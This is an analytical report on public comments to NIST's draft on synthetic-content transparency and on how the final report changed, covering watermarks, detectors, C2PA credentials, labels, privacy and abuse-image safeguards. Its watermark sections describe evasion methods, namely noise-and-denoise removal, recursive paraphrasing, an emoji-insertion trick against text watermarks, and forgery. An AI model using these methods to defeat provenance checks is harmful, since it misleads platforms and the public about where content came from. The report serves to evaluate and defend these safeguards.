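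Garcia, writing for Public Knowledge, was more sceptical. He argued that hiding tracking from users or making it hard to remove can increase the danger to them, a position directly at odds with BSA's. He wanted NIST to recommend that AI companies first consider whether the benefits of tracking justify its risks. He also foresaw copyright owners using incomplete or inaccurate provenance data to support mistaken claims, perhaps automatically. EPIC focused on effectiveness and cautioned NIST that labels and watermarks have limitations that currently undermine them unless other measures are in place.

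The conflict is sharpest over Verance's proposal for durable watermarks that point to metadata in a database. The World Privacy Forum thought that keeping the metadata in separate systems could create more copies and more chances for someone to obtain them. If the newspaper deletes the location from the flood picture but the database keeps the original record, anyone who can read the watermark and query the database could recover the location. To prevent this, the newspaper would have to delete it from every copy, including those that other companies hold.

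Consent also gives little protection against a government, which could require credentials for news footage and so make it illegal for a reporter to opt out. The World Privacy Forum cited an analysis by WITNESS, which found that C2PA could help authorities enforce laws on journalists' identity or demand more information about social media posts. The Forum praised C2PA for publishing its own assessment of possible harms in 2023. The Forum's later *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* described a framework for sharing detailed data about media and the people who create it.

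### Labels and the people who see them

Few people open a manifest, and most see only the caption or icon that a platform derives from it. In NIST's terms, the manifest is indirect disclosure and the caption is direct disclosure. Partnership on AI welcomed these terms, which matched its own, but asked NIST to use them consistently and add them to the draft's main diagram. Consistent use matters because an accurate manifest can lead to a misleading caption, and the two terms help show where the mistake occurred.

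For example, pictures altered with the Pixel 10's AI tools carry the metadata value "Edited using Generative AI", according to IPTC, a body that sets metadata standards for the news media. A platform that displayed only this value would give the same label to a photograph with a lamp post removed and one with a flood added.

Partnership on AI also asked for a separate section on signed metadata, covering its limits and how it could complement other tools. It wanted NIST to analyse the privacy and security of each type of metadata in the draft's chart, from technical details such as resolution to authorship and editing history. The risks differ by type, since a leaked author's name could lead to imprisonment but a leaked resolution would harm almost nobody.

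Partnership on AI's most useful request was for research on whether an AI label helps people who have no information about the source's identity, and how labels compare with methods such as community notes, in which users add context to a post. NIST cited a study in which people lacked confidence in media without provenance information, and other work in which people did not clearly separate provenance from credibility. As long as most genuine pictures have no manifest, labels could therefore make people distrust genuine pictures and believe false content that carries provenance information.

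A good test would have to measure whether labels make people better at telling true posts from false ones. If labels reduce belief in both by 20%, people have become more suspicious without becoming better informed. NIST also raised the concern that people with disabilities or limited language skills who regularly write with AI may face discrimination if platforms label their posts.

Partnership on AI also wanted NIST to cover ways to show that content comes from a real human, with an emphasis on privacy. A label on the content can't show whether a human posted it, because a person can post AI-generated pictures and a bot can repost a real photograph. Requiring a passport from everyone would work better but would end anonymous speech. A possible alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that NIST mentioned in connection with watermarks. In principle, it could let someone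 prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Some institution would still have to decide who gets a credential, and people could lend or sell theirs.

### Adoption, access and security reviews

CDT argued that no single platform, search engine or AI company could make these tools work. It wanted the final report to call for cooperation among developers, platforms, app stores, researchers and users, and to suggest where they could work together. CDT also wrote that platforms should be able to read one another's labels, and that the intended users should be able to understand them.

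The most progress since then has been at the point of capture. The Pixel 10, which Google launched in 2025, attaches Content Credentials to every picture from its camera app. IPTC contrasts this with many earlier systems, which mark only AI-generated content. Google's approach is closer to what Verance wanted, because it records the provenance of ordinary photographs too. Lynch and Hanna report that the app achieved Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines. *Big Tech's C2PA Content Credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (Goldman, 2025) lists Google, Adobe, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta as supporters of C2PA.

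Truepic reports that LinkedIn, YouTube, Meta and TikTok have announced that they use or intend to use Content Credentials, "at various speeds and levels". Bray (2025), in *C2PA For Social Media*, discusses a planned list of verified news publishers whose certificates C2PA software would accept. He objects that such a list can't work for decentralised social networks, which consist of tens of thousands of independent servers run by cooperatives, universities or groups of friends. He suggests that each server sign with the certificate it already uses for secure web connections. The signature would show which server published a picture, but not who took it.

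Announcements of support don't show how often a platform keeps a manifest or displays a label. To calculate that rate, a researcher needs to know how many uploads arrived with valid credentials, and the platform holds that information. Outsiders can upload test files, but a few hundred may not represent ordinary traffic. CDT had anticipated this difficulty. It counted eight places where the draft called for more research and noted that NIST had not specified who should do it or how. It asked NIST to say that AI companies and platforms should give independent researchers data, with privacy protections.

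Researchers' access was getting worse at the time. CDT pointed out that Meta was retiring CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track how posts spread. More than 300 AI researchers had signed a letter saying that companies had suspended the accounts of good-faith investigators or threatened them with legal action. CDT saw more promise in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to give researchers access to data.

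Security reviewers have reached less favourable conclusions than C2PA's supporters. In January 2025, the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, guidance from the National Security Agency and partner agencies, presented verifiable media as critical for transparency. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) concluded that the C2PA specifications fall short. Nine of its eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one, Edward Zieglar, works at the National Security Agency. The eleventh is Krawetz, so the study is not independent of his earlier criticism, but it shows that other security researchers now share it.

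A case involving Nikon cameras shows how a sound signature scheme can fail in use. The issuer of a compromised certificate can revoke it, but the revocation only works if the checking software looks it up. According to SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, open-source checking tools did not do this by default, so pictures signed with compromised Nikon certificates failed the check only when users switched the lookup on. Nikon had responded quickly, but it did not control the software that other people used to check the pictures.

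## What changed in the November 2024 final report

NIST rewrote much of the report between the June deadline and 20 November. The main text went only from 45 pages to 43, but many of its arguments are new.

NIST did not answer comments individually in the final report. It wrote that the report reflected "public feedback", but the April draft already had the same sentence. So when a change matches a comment, the text alone doesn't show that the comment caused it. NIST was also following new research, and for audio watermarks it cited a June 2024 study published after comments had closed.

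These are the closest matches between the changes and the comments:

| Subject | Draft | Final | Matching comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged watermarks | A warning without test results | A separate discussion with test results | Verance |
| Finding metadata stored elsewhere | By fingerprint | By fingerprint or watermark | Verance |
| Signed metadata | A short passage | Sections on signatures, C2PA, certificates and keys | Partnership on AI |
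| Opting in to metadata | "generally recommended" | Such advice is "not enforceable" | World Privacy Forum |
| Labels | Remarks in several chapters | A separate section | Partnership on AI |
| Warning messages to users | Absent | A short passage, mainly about CSAM | Center for Democracy & Technology |

### Watermarks: less confidence, more evidence

In the draft, NIST judged attacks on cryptographic watermarks comparatively difficult. It dropped that claim from the final report and wrote that most current schemes have been "consistently found vulnerable to removal".

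For images, NIST cited a mathematical proof as well as experiments. If a watermark changes each pixel only slightly, an attacker can add enough random noise to obscure it, then use software to remove the noise and reconstruct a clean image. The proof covers every scheme that keeps the watermarked image close to an unmarked original, but not watermarks embedded in a diffusion model's starting noise, because those images have no unmarked original. Researchers have removed those watermarks too, but they needed either enough access to the detector or a large set of watermarked images.

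The results for text depend heavily on length. Recursive paraphrasing, in which a program repeatedly rewords its own output, can cut detection to 20% for passages of about 225 words. In other tests under more practical conditions, paraphrasing reduced accuracy only slightly once texts passed about 400 words. The attacks also differed, so length explains only part of the gap. If rewording leaves 60% of the words green, the z-score is 3 at 225 words and 4 at 400.

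NIST also described a way to evade text watermark detection without paraphrasing. A user asks the model to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. The model chose each word from lists that depended on the emoji before it, so a detector given only the words reconstructs the wrong lists.

Other proofs show that an attacker can in principle defeat any text watermark. NIST pointed out that these proofs rest on assumptions about the attacker's computing power and ability to change a text without spoiling it. But another proof shows that a detector's ability to recognise a source improves exponentially with the number of independent samples. That would help a platform examining hundreds of posts from one account more than a teacher with a single essay.

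The final report added material on forging watermarks, which addresses much of Verance's complaint that the draft's research covered only removing them. Forged watermarks on images reduced detectors' performance by around 5–20%, depending on the method. In one text experiment, attackers used their own unwatermarked model to write passages that detectors attributed to another company's model 80% of the time. NIST thought this might not be a major security risk if the only aim was to identify synthetic text, since the forged passages were synthetic too. The danger is greater when watermarks are used to assign blame, for example if someone makes abuse images appear to come from a particular company's generator.

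NIST accepted part of Verance's argument that forgery matters more than removal, but did not adopt its conclusion. The final report says a missing mark could become a warning sign if provenance data became widespread. It also calls for research on how often people try to remove or forge watermarks in practice and how often they succeed, much as Partnership on AI had asked.

The final report adds a passage on privacy that is closer to Garcia's comment for Public Knowledge. Covert watermarks are hard to remove, and users may not know they are there. A watermark that encodes a user's identity could therefore expose that person long after the picture was made.

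### Detectors: fewer averages, more attention to false accusations

NIST removed the claim that image detection "remains high" before compression or resizing. It instead stressed tests on images from generators that the detector had not seen in training, where detectors tend to make substantial errors. One 2023 paper reported accuracy of 61–70% in such tests.

The draft had given no overall figure for how well detectors identify synthetic text. In the final report, NIST said detectors do little better than chance on short passages, but AUC rises to about 90% at around 750 words. At that AUC, a detector given one synthetic text and one human text still rates the human text as more likely to be synthetic about one time in ten. The best detectors kept an AUC of about 80% or more after paraphrasing.

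NIST described a stricter measure than AUC, because an AUC of 90% doesn't show how many honest students a school's detector would accuse. Some studies fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and report the share of synthetic texts the detector still catches. At that rate, a platform checking 9,900 authentic items would expect about one false flag. NIST added that detectors flag English text as AI-generated more often when the writer is not a native speaker, which supports CDT's fear that errors would affect some groups more than others.

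NIST also moved its discussion of perplexity from the pages on provenance to those on detection. The earlier placement had probably led CDT to confuse perplexity tests with watermarks.

### Signed metadata: C2PA and its critics

In the final report, NIST added a comparison between digital signatures and notarisation. It also noted that AI software inside a camera may have altered a picture even when the camera's signature is genuine.

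In the final report, NIST describes C2PA's specification at some length and states that it has so far been evaluated mainly through C2PA's own study of possible harms. Such a study doesn't measure how well the system works. NIST suggested further analysis, threat evaluations or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also noted that outside experts had raised concerns about C2PA's security and complexity.

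For those concerns, NIST linked to material from Infosys, which had commented on the draft, and from Neal Krawetz's Hacker Factor, which had not. NIST also described SEAL, an alternative file-signing method that Hacker Factor publishes. Krawetz's influence on the final report is easier to document than that of most submitters because NIST cited his work directly.

The final report explains a problem with signing keys that the draft had passed over. A camera often works offline, so its maker must store the secret signing key inside it, where a thief may be able to extract it. Special hardware can protect the key, but NIST reported that some experts doubt this is enough. Photographers who want to sign in their own names must also obtain certificates and look after the keys themselves. News organisations could suffer if freelancers and eyewitnesses cannot do this.

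On privacy, NIST moved towards the World Privacy Forum's position. It acknowledged that a careless or malicious toolmaker could ignore advice to let users opt in. It also recognised that metadata shared across many systems is exposed in many places, and pointed to guidelines that include collecting less data. But the final report only partly matches the Forum's request on biometric data in provenance records. NIST added a warning that synthetic faces and voices can fool biometric security checks, in a new paragraph on cybersecurity and fraud that is closer to M3AAWG's concerns.

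BSA had wanted limits on people's ability to remove metadata. NIST instead wrote that people have more control over their privacy if they can delete metadata.

### Labels may do more harm than no labels

In the new section on labels, NIST reported research in which provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when the information was marked as incomplete or false, people trusted even honest media less than they did with none. If this effect is common, a platform that displays unreliable records could leave its users worse off.

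NIST also drew on an academic analysis that separates two purposes of a label. "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, while "deceptive" warns about its effect. An AI-generated cartoon may not be deceptive, and a real photograph can deceive if its caption is false. NIST used case studies from OpenAI, the BBC and Adobe that Partnership on AI had supplied, but described them as self-reported.

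NIST added a caution to the summary that most of the approaches might be years away from wide use on mobile devices. Google released the Pixel 10, which signs the photographs it takes, in 2025. That was sooner than the caution might suggest, although the approach is not yet in wide use if only one range of phones has it.

### What NIST cut or left out

In the draft, NIST listed copyright and other intellectual property issues among the harms of synthetic content, and "asserting ownership" among the uses of transparency. It removed both from the final report. Officials probably still considered copyright a problem. In October 2024, a month before publishing the final report, NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute named copyright violation as a harm in *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*.

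NIST also removed a passage on how synthetic content can disproportionately harm people who face discrimination because of gender, race or other characteristics. This went against a comment from the Future of Privacy Forum, which had argued that the risks fall hardest on marginalised communities. NIST also cut the draft's concern that platforms might harm people with disabilities who write with AI by labelling their work. It kept narrower examples, including the effect of fake intimate imagery on women in politics.

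Two requests for additions had little success. Partnership on AI wanted NIST to cover ways of proving that a real human is behind content. The U.S. AI Safety Institute mentioned "digital personhood authentication" in its October call, but NIST did not discuss it in the main text of the final report. CDT asked NIST to call on companies to give independent researchers data. The final report has longer lists of research questions but no such call. The institute did invite public and private funders to support research on the subject, which partly addresses CDT's question of who should do the work, but funding does not give researchers access to a platform's records.

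### Abuse images and the problem of consent

The draft treated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery together. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted NIST to separate them because a safeguard that suits one may not suit the other. A filter for CSAM does not need to account for consent, but a filter for intimate images of adults does, and the image alone may not show whether the person agreed to it.

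NIST acknowledged in the draft that consent may not be evident in an image. CDT objected that NIST then recommended filters as if this made little difference. CDT supported removing known non-consensual intimate images from training data, but opposed classifiers that guess at consent or remove sexual content generally. Such classifiers, it argued, could also suppress medical, educational and artistic material and images that adults had agreed to share.

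The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) favoured a much broader restriction. Its staff members van der Watt and Rousay (2024) had answered NIST's first request for information in February. In August, NCOSE (2024) publicly urged OpenAI to forbid anyone to use its models to generate sexual content. In a letter to the company, it also objected to the likely presence of sexually explicit material in OpenAI's training data. A complete ban removes the need to judge consent, but it also blocks the lawful uses that CDT wanted to protect. CDT's approach has a drawback too, because a filter limited to known images cannot block a new fake until someone reports it.

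Thorn focused on children and on prevention throughout a model's development. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, their reply to NIST's first request, describes a working group with leading AI companies that began drawing up "Safety by Design" measures in July 2023. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024) lists responsible sourcing of training data first. It also raises compositional generalisation, a model's ability to combine things it has learned separately.

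NIST added a discussion of "compositional generation" to the final report. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to combine the two, so removing known abuse images from its training data may not be enough. NIST also extended its advice on safety testing, which had covered the period before release, to the whole development process. Both changes fit Thorn's approach.

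In the same chapter, NIST cited research showing that ordinary filters for explicit content miss some of it. The study appears to be by Rachel Hong and colleagues, and Hong's name is also on NIST's list of submitters. But the paper was public by May 2024, so NIST could have found it without her comment.

CDT's suggestions had mixed results:

- **Separate treatment.** NIST kept the joint chapter but added that safeguards may not work equally well for both kinds of material, and that much adult nudity is consensual or shows nobody real.
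- **Filtering.** NIST wrote that blocking keywords would probably help less with intimate images because of the difficulty of establishing consent. It still described training classifiers on sexually explicit content and using them to clean datasets, the practice CDT had criticised.
- **Messages to users.** CDT had proposed warnings, and a question asking whether the person to be depicted had consented. NIST mentioned warnings for people seeking CSAM, but not the question about consent.
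- **Shared databases.** CDT had named StopNCII and Take It Down, which use fingerprints to find known images. NIST added StopNCII as an example of a system in which victims identify the images themselves.
- **Legal protection.** CDT had suggested that developers might need safe harbours, or exemptions from liability, to build CSAM filters. NIST stated that companies had no immunity when testing whether models could produce such material, and called for research on the effect of the law, but did not recommend an exemption.

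This arrangement is weakest in its reliance on victims, who may have to discover and report a fake of themselves before any database can help. NIST seems to have recognised this, as it called for ways to relieve victims of the burden of proof and to notify them when someone has violated their privacy.

A sentence about fingerprints in the final report is evidently missing the word "not." In the draft, NIST wrote that sharing fingerprints "may not prevent the harms" of synthetic abuse images but could reduce them. The final version begins "This solution will prevent all harms" and then continues as before.

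NIST also cut its statement that synthetic abuse images help normalise violence even when they depict nobody real. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that producing synthetic images can still harm real children if the model was trained on abuse images of them, or if the result resembles an identifiable child. The final report includes a new warning that abusers could put an AI watermark on a genuine abuse image to make investigators less likely to look for the child.

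### After publication

NIST announced the final report on the first day of a two-day meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, where synthetic content was on the agenda. On 20 January 2025, two months after publication, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the federal guidance and labelling instructions that were supposed to follow. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

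The report's advice had always been voluntary, so people could still use it after the revocation. NIST continued related work in 2025, including its contest between text generators and detectors and its pilot project for drafting AI standards.

Child-safety specialists still refer people to the report. In her September 2025 presentation *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff (2025) listed it beside a recommended practice on child safety in generative models from the IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards. Such references are a modest influence for a report that was meant to lead to federal guidance.
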